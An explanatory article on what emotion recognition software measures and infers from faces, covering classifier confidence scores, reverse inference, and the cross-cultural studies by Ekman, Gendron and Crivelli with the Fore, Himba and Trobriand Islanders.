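# Facial Expression and Felt Emotion: What Emotion Recognition Software Can and Cannot Infer

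## What emotion recognition software measures and what it infers

Emotion recognition software takes images of a face and outputs emotion labels, usually with a score for each. Developers have used it in job interviews, classrooms, airports and cars. In December 2005, newspapers reported that the computer vision researcher Nicu Sebe and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam had run an early program on a reproduction of the *Mona Lisa*. The program scored her 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry.

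Researchers analyzed the Mona Lisa with emotion recognition software as a bit of fun, The Seattle Times (2005) reported in *"Mona Lisa" smile is no mystery, scientists discover*. The software compares a face with a neutral picture of the same person. Leonardo left no such picture, so Sebe, one of the researchers, blended the faces of ten women of Mediterranean ancestry as a substitute. Harro Stokman, an Amsterdam professor who took part, conceded that the result was unscientific because the software was not designed for subtle emotions. He still thought its reading of 83% happy showed that happiness was clearly the woman's main emotion. He was inferring what someone felt five hundred years ago from the software's measurements of the curve of a painted mouth and the creases around painted eyes.

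### From picture to label

*Authentic facial expression analysis* (Sebe, Lew and colleagues, 2006) describes the kind of system the Amsterdam group was building at the time. A person marks the corners of the eyes and mouth in the first frame of a video, and the program uses those marks to fit a three-dimensional wire mesh to the face. As the face moves, the program tracks the mesh and converts its deformations into numbers, one for each of several predefined movements of the brows, eyelids and mouth. A classifier, which is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories, then uses those numbers to calculate which emotion label is most probable. The developers choose the labels beforehand, so the program could label the *Mona Lisa* happy or disgusted but not bored.

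Current systems do the same job without the hand marking. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University and MIT. A detector first finds the face, draws a box around it and straightens it. A second network locates landmarks, fixed points such as the corners of the eyes, by mapping where each point probably lies and reading its coordinates off the map. A third network, initially trained to recognise individual people, condenses the overall look of the face into a list of numbers. The program joins that list to the landmark information and passes the result to separate modules for muscle movements, gaze direction and emotion. The emotion module is a single network layer that outputs one of eight labels.

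In this design, the muscle module and the emotion module run in parallel. The software learned to map pictures directly to emotion labels from AffectNet, a collection of about a million labeled face images. It does not first detect a lowered brow and then look up its meaning, and nobody had to write a rule linking a movement to a feeling. Other designs do identify muscle movements as an intermediate step. *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop* (Shen, 2026) sketches one such scheme. In either case, the link between face and emotion word comes from the labels on the training images, which are mostly the judgments of people looking at pictures.

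### Action units

Psychologists and software developers describe facial movements using the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides visible movements into numbered action units, each corresponding to one muscle or a small group of muscles. In action unit 4, the brows come down. In action unit 6, part of the ring-shaped muscle around the eye contracts and raises the cheeks. In action unit 12, the zygomaticus major muscle pulls the corners of the lips.

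A coder who writes down action units 6 and 12 has recorded a smile without claiming that the person is happy. The smile is a facial configuration, a set of facial movements described without naming an emotion. The configuration that a theory assigns to an emotion is that emotion's predicted configuration. For happiness it is 6 with 12, and for anger it is some kind of scowl, though the details vary between publications. A 1983 version of the scowl combines lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips (4, 5, 7 and 23), and others add or drop a unit. Full configurations are less common than textbook pictures suggest. In *Recognizing Action Units for Facial Expression Analysis*, Tian, Kanade and Cohn wanted computers to detect single action units because they thought people more often communicate with a change in one or two features.

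*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of the evidence on faces and emotion by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors, collected the figures then available on how accurately people and software detect the units. Human coders train for weeks, and their agreement with one another on individual units approaches .80. Software matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, frontal, posed faces. In a 2017 contest with less controlled pictures, accuracy fell below 83%, and a score from zero to one that penalizes both missed and false detections stayed under .65. Those numbers are old, and Hu and colleagues report that their toolkit is more accurate than its predecessor. More important here, there is a standard for checking the software's detections. If a developer disputes its output on whether a brow moved, a trained coder can look at the video again.

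### What the score means

Amazon's image analysis service, Rekognition, returns an emotion type such as HAPPY, CALM or CONFUSED with a confidence from 0 to 100. In the documentation page *Emotion*, Amazon tells developers that the output is "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state" and gives the example of someone who puts on a sad face without being sad. Rekognition also returns whether the face is smiling, with its own confidence, which Amazon documents in *Smile*. A single photograph could score 99 on both, although the first score would apply to an emotion label and the second to the visible shape of the mouth.

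The confidence score comes from how developers train a classifier. For each training image, the network divides a total probability of 1 among the available labels. The training procedure then computes a penalty, in its simplest form −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the image's actual label. The penalty is zero if p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so over many images the network learns to give higher probability to the labels the images carry. A score of 80% for "angry" is therefore an estimated 80% chance that a picture like this one would be labeled "angry". If the estimates are well calibrated, about eight in ten pictures with that score do carry that label. The calculation does not include the strength of the person's emotion, so a faint but unambiguous smile can score higher for "happy" than an expression of intense delight that also resembles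 surprise.

The *Mona Lisa*'s four scores add up to 100 because they are shares of the same total. If the program had also offered "amused", some of her 83 points would probably have gone there, with no change in the painting. *The sulk behind the smile of the 'Mona Lisa'* (Connor, 2005) reports that Sebe took the scores to show a blend of emotions, and suggested that the disgust might explain why some viewers see irony in the smile. People may well feel blends, but a classifier also splits its probability when the feeling is simple and the picture is unclear, and the scores look the same in both cases.

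Sebe's software also rated the figure in Edvard Munch's *The Scream* as much more surprised than frightened, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What if your laptop knew how you felt?*. The predicted configurations for fear and surprise both include raised brows, raised upper lids and an open mouth. They differ mainly in whether the brows also draw together and the lips stretch sideways. Munch painted very little of that detail, which may fully explain the result.

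Shen based an art installation on how easily viewers accept a number as a measure of emotion. A camera program draws a box around the visitor and displays a percentage, which is the program's confidence score for whether a person is standing there. The installation adds the word "Happy".

### Movement, perceived emotion and felt emotion

A result such as "angry, 80%" can stand for three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

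| Claim | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Facial movement | The brows lowered and the lips tightened | A FACS coder, or electrodes over the facial muscles |
| Perceived emotion | Observers would call this face angry | Ask observers |
| Felt emotion | The person was angry | Usually, ask the person |

Some products only need to measure facial expressions, without inferring emotions. In 2020, a Canon subsidiary fitted its Beijing office with doors that open when someone smiles (Northeastern Global News, *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?*, 2026). An employee in a bad mood can still open them by smiling, which isn't an error because the doors only have to detect the smile.

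An emotion classifier moves from the first claim, about movement, to the second, about perceived emotion, by applying what it learned from labelled pictures. When it does this well, it predicts how observers would label the face. No later stage of the processing infers what the person feels. People make that inference outside the software, when a developer names the output "emotion", or a recruiter reads "angry" and concludes that the applicant is angry. Stokman made it about the *Mona Lisa*. Sebe was more careful and told Connor that the smile would remain ambiguous, because nobody knows the context in which she was smiling.

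The technical literature often blurs the same boundary. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit and sorts its eleven functions by level. Landmarks, action units and expressions count as observable behaviour. Pain, and how pleasant and how aroused a person's state is, count as psychological states inferred from the face, and depression and personality as longer-lasting ones. The scheme is sensible, but Wu and colleagues also define expression recognition as identifying "emotion-induced" expressions, and no one can observe in a picture whether an emotion induced the expression. They are more careful about personality. The toolkit has separate functions for the traits that observers see in a person and the traits the person really has, but it makes no such distinction in its emotion labels.

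### Reasoning back from the face

Inferring the emotion presumed to have caused an observed facial expression is a reverse inference. Barrett and colleagues write it as P(emotion | configuration), the probability that a person is in a certain emotional state given a certain facial configuration. A security officer who sees a scowl and suspects anger is relying on P(anger | scowl) being high. Most experiments on how people move their faces instead put people into an emotional state and count the configurations they show. This gives P(configuration | emotion), for instance how often angry people scowl.

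The two can lie far apart. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) / P(scowl)

P(anger) is the base rate, meaning how common anger is in the situation before anyone looks at a face. P(scowl) counts every scowl, including those of people who are concentrating, confused or squinting into the sun. Even if angry people nearly always scowled, most scowls in a quiet office would have nothing to do with anger, because concentration is so much more common there. The software's scores also depend on assumed base rates. Hu and colleagues give rare labels extra weight in training to keep common labels from dominating. As a result, the scores come out roughly as if all eight labels were equally common, which they are not in an office or a classroom.

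Barrett and colleagues set four criteria that a facial configuration must meet to count as the expression of an emotion. Reliability is how often the configuration appears when the emotion is present. If it is low, an observer who relies on the configuration to detect anger will miss people who are angry. Specificity is how rarely the configuration appears when the emotion is absent, and if it is low, the observer will see anger in people who have none. Generalizability is whether reliability and specificity hold across situations, individuals and cultures, and in particular outside the laboratory. Validity is whether the people in the study were really in the emotional state in question. To establish it, researchers must show that the configuration matches other evidence of the emotion, preferably evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

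"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered," a 2019 review, takes its thresholds for reliability from a 1999 paper by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner. If people make the expected facial configuration in 70% to 90% of instances of an emotion, that counts as strong support; 40% to 69% is moderate and 20% to 39% is weak. Keltner is a leading defender of shared emotional expressions, so the thresholds did not originate with sceptics. Researchers usually test only whether a configuration appears more often than chance would predict, which is an easier standard to meet. A result can meet it and still be of little use for judging a single face. It can also mislead, because a man who scowls through an entire experiment will appear to scowl reliably when angry.

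### Why felt emotion is hard to check

Validity is the criterion that researchers almost never test, because they would need an independent way to tell that a person is angry, and bodily measurements do not seem to provide one. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies that induced emotions in adults and recorded activity of the autonomic nervous system, which governs heart rate, sweating and similar functions. They looked for emotional "fingerprints". A fingerprint for anger would be a bodily pattern similar enough from one episode of anger to the next, and different enough from the patterns for fear or sadness, to identify anger.

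The body did change during emotions, and on average 59.4% of the measures increased. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and results for the same emotion varied a good deal between studies. How experimenters induced the emotion, by showing a film or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of that variation. In anger, for example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions.

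The psychologist Robert Levenson has argued that laboratory methods may be too weak, and that distinct bodily patterns could emerge when the emotion is strong enough, as it often is in ordinary life. The meta-analysis cannot rule this out because it covers laboratory studies. Barrett is also one of its senior authors, and her own theory predicts its result. Individual brain imaging studies have found patterns of activity that separate anger from fear or sadness, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the patterns fail to replicate from study to study. They allow that present instruments may be too coarse.

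Researchers mostly ask people what they feel, but self-report has well-known weaknesses. Answers depend on a person's beliefs about emotion and on their ability to put feelings into words, which some people find very hard (a difficulty called alexithymia). A person can also be in an emotional state without noticing it. The main alternative is for the experimenter to decide what people feel, for example by assuming that a snake frightens them, but this assumes part of what the study is supposed to find out. Studies that look for a distinct bodily pattern for each emotion have the same problem, because somebody has to decide which recordings are recordings of anger before anyone can compare them.

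In an early attempt to build a database of genuine expressions, Sebe and colleagues hid a camera in a video kiosk that played film trailers, then interviewed the people who had stopped to watch about what they had felt. Of more than 60 people, 28 students agreed to be in the database. The researchers noted that some of them had looked sad when they were actually happy, which they could only have known from the interviews. Someone could argue that the students' faces were right and their reports were wrong, and no third measurement exists that would settle the question. But a seller of emotion recognition software needs evidence that faces are more reliable than self-reports, and can only get it from people's reports or other people's impressions.

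### Three theories of what faces do

Basic emotion theory, which Ekman did most to develop, holds that certain emotions evolved with their own typical, universal expressions. The usual six are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, though recent versions propose twenty or more. On this theory, each emotion has a prototypical expression, and real expressions vary around it. Larger departures, such as smiling while furious, come from something other than the emotion itself: deliberate suppression, a cultural "dialect", or display rules, the learned norms about which expressions to show, hide or exaggerate, and to whom. If the theory is right, the face carries real information about feeling, and software has to recognise the prototype despite the variation.

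The behavioural ecology view, associated mainly with the psychologist Alan Fridlund, treats facial displays as signals of social intent. A smile invites someone to stay or play, and a scowl warns them to back off. Displays evolved because they influence the people who see them, so a person's displays should depend heavily on who is watching and what the person wants from them. Those who hold this view accept that a smiling person feels something, but they don't think the smile is there to report it. A classifier trained on such displays might predict what people are about to do better than what they feel.

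Barrett's theory of constructed emotion starts from this variation. It holds that the brain builds each emotional episode, including its expression, to fit the situation, drawing on past experience and learned emotion concepts. People may shout, cry, freeze or laugh in anger, and each of these requires a different bodily state and a different face. "Anger" therefore names a varied set of episodes with no single core pattern. If that is right, software could seldom infer emotion from the face alone and would also need information about the situation and the person. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which facial expressions occur in which situations. Barrett and colleagues note that experimenters rarely test specific predictions about context and mostly just compare results for the face with chance.

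None of the three camps claims a strict match between one facial configuration and one emotion. Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, both basic emotion theorists, wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of muscle actions and every experience of an emotion. Barrett and colleagues quote them with approval but object that researchers who accept the point still design experiments around one face per emotion. The camps disagree about how much expressions vary and why. Basic emotion theorists expect the prototypical expression to remain diagnostic once display rules and similar influences are accounted for, and the other two camps do not.

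Machine learning studies have not settled whether emotional expressions are universal. *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Barrett and co-authors reviewed such studies by both supporters of universal expressions and constructionists in a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They concluded that the models had reproduced the assumptions and examples their makers gave them. For example, a network trained on scowls labelled "anger" will label scowls as anger, whichever theory is true.

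## The New Guinea photograph studies and the six emotion labels

The emotion labels on training images come from a short list that predates the software. Microsoft's Emotion API, which labeled emotions in pictures of faces, offered anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Microsoft described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions", in a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote. Without contempt and neutral, the list is the usual six of basic emotion theory. The case for calling these six universal began with photographs that American psychologists showed to people around the world in the late 1960s, and it relies heavily on the answers of the Fore, a people of Papua New Guinea.

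### From Darwin to the learned face

For *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), Charles Darwin sent 16 questions to Englishmen living or travelling in eight parts of the world. They replied that they saw the same expressions there as in England. In *Facial Expressions*, Ekman (1999) reviews the dispute while admitting that he is "not a disinterested commentator". He rejects Darwin's evidence by modern standards because Darwin had too few informants in each country, relied on what Englishmen thought other people were feeling, and asked leading questions. For example, Darwin asked whether people express astonishment by opening the eyes and mouth wide and raising the eyebrows.

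By the mid-twentieth century, prominent social scientists held that people learn most expressions from their culture. In 1940, the social psychologist Otto Klineberg accepted that crying, laughing and trembling are universal, but not that expressions of anger, fear, disgust or sadness are. Ray Birdwhistell, an anthropologist who studied body movement as a kind of language, began by looking for universal expressions. He changed his mind partly because some people smiled in unpleasant surroundings as well as pleasant ones.

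### How the researchers chose the faces

The emotion theorist Silvan Tomkins revived Darwin's idea in the early 1960s and had actors pose emotions for the camera. According to the Paul Ekman Group, he helped Ekman and another psychologist, Carroll Izard, refine and extend Darwin's list of expressions. He told neither man about the other. Ekman (1993) says finding this out was unwelcome but good for the science, because it provided independent replications. The replications were not fully independent, since both men used photographs from Tomkins's collection.

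Earlier researchers had shown viewers every pose an actor attempted. Ekman's group scored the visible muscle movements in hundreds of Tomkins's pictures and kept those that met preset criteria for what each emotion should look like. Izard showed a large set to American students and kept the pictures they agreed on. The list of six emotions partly reflects how consistently viewers labelled the poses. Tomkins's actors had also posed interest and shame, but viewers labelled those less consistently and the early studies left them out. Contempt shared a category with disgust at first, and Ekman concedes that the later evidence for a separate contempt expression comes only from literate cultures.

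### The word lists of 1969

In 1969, Ekman, Friesen and E. Richard Sorenson, who had gone to New Guinea as a cinematographer, published results from five countries or territories. Viewers chose one emotion word for each face. Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the results. The numbers below are the percentages of viewers who chose the predicted word. Where another word was more popular, the cell gives that word instead.

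| Face shown | United States | Brazil | Japan | Fore, answering in Pidgin | Fore, answering in Fore | Sadong, Borneo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
| Fear | 88 | 77 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Disgust or contempt | 82 | 86 | 82 | 29 | 44 | sadness, 26 |
| Anger | 69 | 82 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Surprise | 91 | 82 | 87 | 38 | fear, 45 | 36 |
| Sadness | 73 | 82 | 74 | 55 | anger, 56 | 52 |

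Someone guessing among six words would pick the expected one about 17% of the time. Averaged across the six faces, the Americans picked it 83% of the time, the Brazilians 84%, the Japanese 77%, and the Fore who answered in Pidgin, a language New Guineans use with outsiders and with one another, 54%. Only for the happy face did all the groups do equally well.

Ekman says it would count against universality if most people in one culture judged a face to show one emotion and most people in another judged it to show a different one. He writes that this never happened in the literate countries he reviews. But in the 1969 table, 56% of the Fore who answered in their own language called the sad face angry, while clear majorities in the United States, Brazil and Japan called it sad. A bad translation could explain this difference. Ekman lists poorly translated words and an unfamiliar task among the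 technical problems that can lower agreement, and both were likely among people with no written language.

### A story and three faces

The study that became famous did not use the word list. In 1967 Ekman went to the South Fore, who still used stone tools. Most had met few outsiders or none, and by his account they had never seen a photograph, magazine, film or television. Their isolation mattered because Birdwhistell had objected that people in literate countries might all have learned the same expressions from the same mass media.

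Ekman and Friesen borrowed a procedure from a 1927 study of children too young to read. In their main study, published in 1971, a translator read out a story and the listener pointed to the photograph of the face that fitted it. Adults chose from three photographs and children from two. Ekman had earlier shown people single photographs and asked them to make up what had happened to the person, and he based the test stories on the most common themes.

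In the sadness story, the person's child or mother has died. In the anger story, the person is about to fight, and in the happiness story, friends have come. For disgust, the person is looking at something disliked or something that smells bad, and for surprise, the person is looking at something new and unexpected. The fear story is much longer. Someone is alone in the house, the village is empty, there is no knife, axe or bow, and a wild pig is standing in the doorway and won't move. Four of the six stories also include a word for the feeling, so listeners heard about the pig and also that the person was "very afraid".

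Between 26 and 92 adults judged each set of photographs. The ranges below cover the different combinations of incorrect faces that the researchers showed with the predicted one.

| Story | Adults choosing the predicted face, out of three | Children, out of two |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 86–100% | 87–100% |
| Anger | 82–87% | 90% |
| Sadness | 69–87% | 76–89% |
| Disgust | 77–89% | 78–95% |
| Surprise | 65–71% | 95–100% |
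| Fear, with no surprised face on offer | 64–87% | 88–100% |
| Fear, with a surprised face on offer | 28–52% | not tested |

The children scored higher than the adults, as Penn State's textbook notes, but their test was easier because they had fewer pictures to choose from. If people who don't know the answer guess at random, the share who do know is (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), where p is the share who chose the predicted picture and n is the number of pictures. When the sad face was shown with an angry and a frightened one, 81% of adults chose it, so about 72% knew the answer. When it was shown with only an angry face, 85% of children chose it, so about 70% knew.

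These are strong results. Someone who could only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones would pass the happiness items, because happiness was the only clearly pleasant emotion included. But that person could not have told an angry face from a frightened and a sad one, and 87% of the adults did. The sadness story also largely resolves the puzzle of 1969, because it shows that the Fore could tell sad faces from angry ones when the question made sense to them. Four of the story's five sets included an angry face, and at least 69% still chose the sad one.

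### Fear and surprise

Fear was the exception. When adults chose between a frightened, a surprised and a sad face, only 28% matched the frightened face to the story of the man with the pig, fewer than the third expected from guessing. Penn State reports that 67% chose the surprised face. The reverse mistake was less common. For the surprise story, 71% of adults and 18 of 19 children chose the surprised face even when a frightened face was among the choices.

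Someone facing a wild pig might well be surprised too. In the story, the pig has been standing there for a few minutes, presumably to rule out surprise, but a listener could still picture the first moment. The posed fear and surprise faces also look much alike, and people within a single culture confuse them. Ekman still believes that fear and surprise have separate expressions, though he acknowledges that the evidence comes only from literate cultures. Emotion recognition software usually offers both labels.

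Ekman also videotaped some of the Fore showing how their faces would look if they were in one of the stories, and played the tapes to Americans. By his account, the Americans had no trouble judging the emotions except, again, fear and surprise. In *Relativity in the Perception of Emotion Across Cultures*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Barrett, Gendron (2013) puts the overall accuracy at 36%. That is about twice the rate expected from guessing among six words, and well below what Americans scored on the selected photographs of actors.

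### From matching to universality

In the abstract of their 1971 paper, Ekman and Friesen wrote that the results support the hypothesis that certain facial muscle patterns are universally associated with distinct emotions. They reasoned that if people who had never seen a film or a magazine connect a scowl with a fight and a wrinkled nose with a bad smell, as Americans do, they cannot have learned the connection from the media. Evolution is the most likely source, but Ekman also allows for the possibility of what he calls species-constant learning, in which people everywhere learn the same expressions because some experiences are the same for everyone.

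Agreement among literate groups added to the evidence. Ekman's review covers 21 countries, ten of them non-Western. A majority of viewers chose the predicted word for the happy, sad and disgusted faces in all 21 countries, for surprise in 20, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18. In the six cases without a majority, the predicted word was the most common answer.

In a 1994 review, the psychologist James Russell criticized the method, mainly for its use of forced choice, in which viewers must pick from a short list of words, stories or faces. A viewer who thinks a scowling man looks puzzled or determined cannot say so, and may choose "anger" as the nearest word available. Viewers also usually judged the whole series of faces against the same list (a within-subject design), so they could compare the faces and work by elimination. Penn State's textbook describes this happening in class, where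 many students matching seven faces to seven emotions say they identify disgust first and contempt last, so they may choose contempt only because it is the one word left.

Russell also objected to the photographs, which were poses that researchers had selected for clarity. Izard had more or less guaranteed high agreement among Americans by discarding the pictures they disagreed about. Ekman's selection by muscle movement is better in this respect, but it still tests the configurations the theory predicts rather than a sample of the faces people make.

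People agree less about what a face shows when they use their own words than when they choose from a list, as we would expect if forced choice inflates agreement. Gendron cites an experiment from 1935 in which supplying words raised accuracy by 16%, and Izard's own comparison, in which it rose by 26%. Gendron thinks this is not only because a list jogs the memory, as a multiple-choice exam does, since viewers will also agree on a wrong label if the list includes it and leaves out the predicted one.

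Changing the options can change what a face appears to mean. In *Are Facial Displays Social?*, Fernández-Dols, Carrera and Russell (2002) showed 20 Canadian students two photographs of the same person, one with an emotional expression and one neutral. They also gave the students two sentences, one in which the person was thinking "We have won the prize!" and one in which the person was saying it to John. The students paired the expressive face with the spoken sentence in 81% of 220 trials. When the study was repeated with 40 Spanish and Canadian students, the figure was 72%. If viewers took the face only as a sign of feeling, they would have had no reason to prefer the spoken version. The samples were small, but many of the faces came from Ekman and Friesen's own collection, and with these options viewers linked them to communication, much as the behavioural ecology view would predict.

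### The replies

Ekman and Izard both published replies in 1994. Ekman argued that if the words on the list had nothing to do with the faces, viewers would have scattered their answers as if choosing among nonsense syllables. This shows that the words are relevant, but they could still be only roughly right, since people can agree on the best of six poor options.

His stronger argument is that people who choose their own words use ones similar to those on the lists. Izard found this in Britain, France, Greece and the United States, and other researchers found it in Malaysia, including among the Temuan, an aboriginal group. Russell himself, with two colleagues, had asked Canadians, Greeks and Japanese to label photographs freely. In 17 of 18 comparisons the most common word was the predicted one, and the exception was again fear, which the Japanese most often called surprise. But the most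 common word may come from well under half the viewers, and Ekman admits that Izard and the Malaysian study gave little information about how they grouped different words into one emotion.

Izard argued that even infants can recognise emotions in others before they learn language, so emotion words could hardly create that ability. Gendron answers with evidence from older children, who learn the word "disgust" at about four and a half on average and begin to tell disgusted faces from frightened ones only at around the same age.

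Russell also questioned the fieldwork, drawing on Sorenson's own 1975 account to argue that the researchers had influenced the Fore's answers. Ekman replied that Sorenson had no training in social science, did not know the languages well and was present only in the first year, before the team introduced its precautions. This is a reasonable defence of the 1971 study, which Sorenson did not see, but it does little to defend the 1969 paper, which he co-authored.

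The anthropologist Karl Heider had spent years with the Dani of West Irian, in the western half of New Guinea, who do not have words for all six emotions. He learned Ekman's procedure to disprove the findings, but he and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch got nearly the same results as Ekman. This is a better answer to the concern about bias, because the experimenters' hopes are unlikely to have produced results they didn't expect. The Dani study used the same kind of stories and choices, though, so it doesn't answer the objection to forced choice.

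### How much people agree

Researchers disagree partly about how much agreement universality requires. Scores fall in steps from Western groups to literate non-Western groups to isolated ones, and Fernández-Dols and colleagues describe them as proportional to the amount of Western influence. Isolated groups still connect smiles with happiness but score noticeably lower on the other emotions. Barrett's *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples* gives an average of about 72% for literate non-Western samples, including those from Japan, Malaysia and Ethiopia. Ekman's 1987 study of ten cultures, which used forced choice and only Caucasian faces, produced averages across the six emotions from 75% in Sumatra to 88% in the United States.

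Elfenbein and Ambady (2002), in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, combined the existing research, which covered 87 articles and more than 22,000 participants. People everywhere recognised emotions at better than chance levels. They were more accurate with faces from their own national, ethnic or regional group, at just under 80% compared with 68% for other groups. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, measured by factors such as physical distance and telephone calls. Members of majorities were worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging majorities.

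Barrett attributes the gap to people having more practice with the structure of faces like their own. Some of it could also come from the materials, because one group's photographs may be clearer than another's. Only studies in which both groups judge both sets of faces can separate these explanations. The same question arises for software when the people who labelled its training images come from a different group than the people it analyzes.

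Russell, in *Facial expressions of emotion* (1995), conceded that the amount of universality is "greater than 0% and less than 100%". He called the common ground Minimal Universality, meaning that people everywhere can infer something from a face. Ekman dislikes the percentages and prefers to say that some aspects of expression are universal and others cultural. Gendron (2018) reports that newer fieldwork in small-scale societies has found more diversity than Ekman did.

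### What the Fore were asked

All these figures measure how people judge faces, mostly actors' faces. The anthropologist Margaret Mead pointed out in 1975 that even if poses are universal, spontaneous expressions may not be. Ekman thought it illogical to suppose that people could recognize a posed expression without having seen the real one in daily life. But they need not have seen it often. People can know that a wrinkled nose stands for disgust even if they seldom wrinkle their own noses when disgusted.

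Ekman himself writes that a universal connection between expression and emotion leaves open whether the face is connected to the feeling, the bodily changes, the social situation or only the message that another person takes from the expression. Russell argues in Emotion Researcher's *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* that surprisingly little evidence supports the assumption that happiness makes people smile and anger makes them frown. The story studies could not supply this evidence, because Ekman and Friesen asked the Fore which photograph went with a story and did not measure how their faces moved when they were sad or afraid themselves.

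Ekman observed a few spontaneous expressions in New Guinea. He filmed two men hearing a recording of themselves for the first time and saw happiness mixed with surprise. He also angered a woman by looking directly at her in public, and she made exactly the face he had already identified as anger. He reports that she was angry but gives no evidence for it beyond the situation and her face.

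## Himba and Trobriand readings of the same faces

In 1967, a Fore listener could match a face only with an emotion that the researchers had put into the story. According to *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, critics in the 2010s complained that the evidence for universal expressions came from too few cultures and that researchers had assumed Western laboratory methods would work anywhere. Two teams then took different tests to small, isolated societies. Maria Gendron's team removed the emotion words from the task for half of its participants. Carlos Crivelli, a psychologist, and Sergio Jarillo, an anthropologist, kept the words but learned the local languages, and also asked what the person pictured was communicating to others. Neither team was neutral, since Barrett belonged to one and Russell to the other.

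### Sorting faces into piles

The Himba are seminomadic goat and cattle herders in north-western Namibia. *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, 2014) compared 54 Himba from two remote villages with 67 Americans at the Boston Museum of Science. Both groups received the same 36 photographs, in which six African Americans each posed anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face.

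Half the participants sorted the photographs freely, into as many piles as they liked, so long as the people in each pile were feeling the same emotion. The other half first heard six words, the five emotions and "neutral", in English or in the Himba's dialect of Otji-Herero, and the experimenter repeated the list as they sorted. If people everywhere see the same emotions in these faces, the free sorters should have made one pile per pose, and hearing the words should have made little difference.

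The researchers counted how often people put each pair of photographs in the same pile, then grouped the photographs that most often went together into six clusters. Without the emotion words, the Americans separated the smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces but mixed the pouts (sadness) with the wrinkled noses (disgust). With the words, they separated all six expressions. Himba participants who sorted without the words kept the smiling and wide-eyed faces apart from the rest, and to some extent the neutral ones, but mixed the scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. Those given the words still mixed these unpleasant expressions and put more of them with the neutral faces, so only the smiling and wide-eyed clusters stayed clear.

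Gendron and colleagues also calculated how consistently each person kept the photographs of one emotion together. The average was 67% for the Americans and 50% for the Himba. The 50% is hard to interpret by itself, because the score counts a photograph left on its own as a success and the score that random sorting would produce is unknown. The average for the two groups together was 54% without the emotion words and 59% with them, a difference that could be chance. The claim that emotion words shape what people see therefore depends mostly on the clusters.

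The groups differed more clearly in how they described their piles when the experimenter asked an open question, "What is in this pile?" The American free sorters each used an average of 4.5 words like "sadness" or "disgust", compared with 0.8 for the Himba. The Himba more often described behaviour, such as laughing or looking at something, with an average of 2.4 such descriptions each, compared with 0.8 for the Americans.

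The difference in pile names could be just a way of talking, so Gendron and colleagues tested whether behaviour also explained how people sorted the faces. Online raters in North America judged how far each face showed a behaviour, such as crying or smelling, or an emotion. The behaviour ratings explained 60% to 83% of the variation along each dimension of the Himba's free sorts, and the emotion ratings did not explain significantly more. For the Americans, the emotion ratings explained significantly more on two of four dimensions. But the extra variation they explained was about the same in both groups, 6 to 12 percentage points for the Himba and 2 to 11 for the Americans. It reached statistical significance only in the American data, where the ratings left less of the sorting unexplained. This result is therefore weak evidence that the two groups sorted on different principles, and the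 pile names are better evidence.

In her thesis, Gendron also tried to get Americans to interpret faces in terms of behaviours instead of mental states. Their perceptions hardly changed, so Americans may find it hard to stop seeing feelings in faces.

### The gasping face

Trobriand Islanders live by gardening and fishing on coral islands east of mainland Papua New Guinea. Jarillo spent 21 months there and Crivelli seven, and they ran their experiments in Kilivila, the local language, without a translator. They tested children and adolescents, who have less contact with outsiders than adults do.

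In *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies* (2016), Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues asked 68 Trobriand and 113 Spanish children to point to the person who felt a certain emotion. The six photographs showed a smile, a pout, a scowl, a wrinkled nose, a neutral face and a gasping face. The gasping face, with raised brows and stretched, parted lips, is the predicted expression for fear. Each child heard only one emotion word, so none could choose by elimination. The researchers repeated the test with 36 Mwani children on Matemo, an island off Mozambique whose people live mostly by fishing. These children heard all five words, and about half of them saw short videos instead of photographs. The videos made almost no difference to their overall scores.

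*The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (Crivelli, Russell and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar test that used all five words and added a card for "none of these". Another 36 Trobrianders, aged 9 to 15, took part. The table gives the percentage who chose the predicted face. Guessing among six faces would produce about 17%.

| Emotion word | Spanish children | Trobriand children, one word each | Trobriand adolescents, all five words | Mwani children |
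|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100 | 58 | 100 | 56 |
| Sadness | 98 | 46 | 53 | 22 |
| Fear | 93 | 31 | 39 | 53 |
| Disgust | 83 | 25 | 22 | 39 |
| Anger | 91 | 7 | 6 | 22 |

Trobrianders almost never chose the scowl for anger. They most often chose the gasping face, 30% of the time in the one-word test and 56% in the five-word test.

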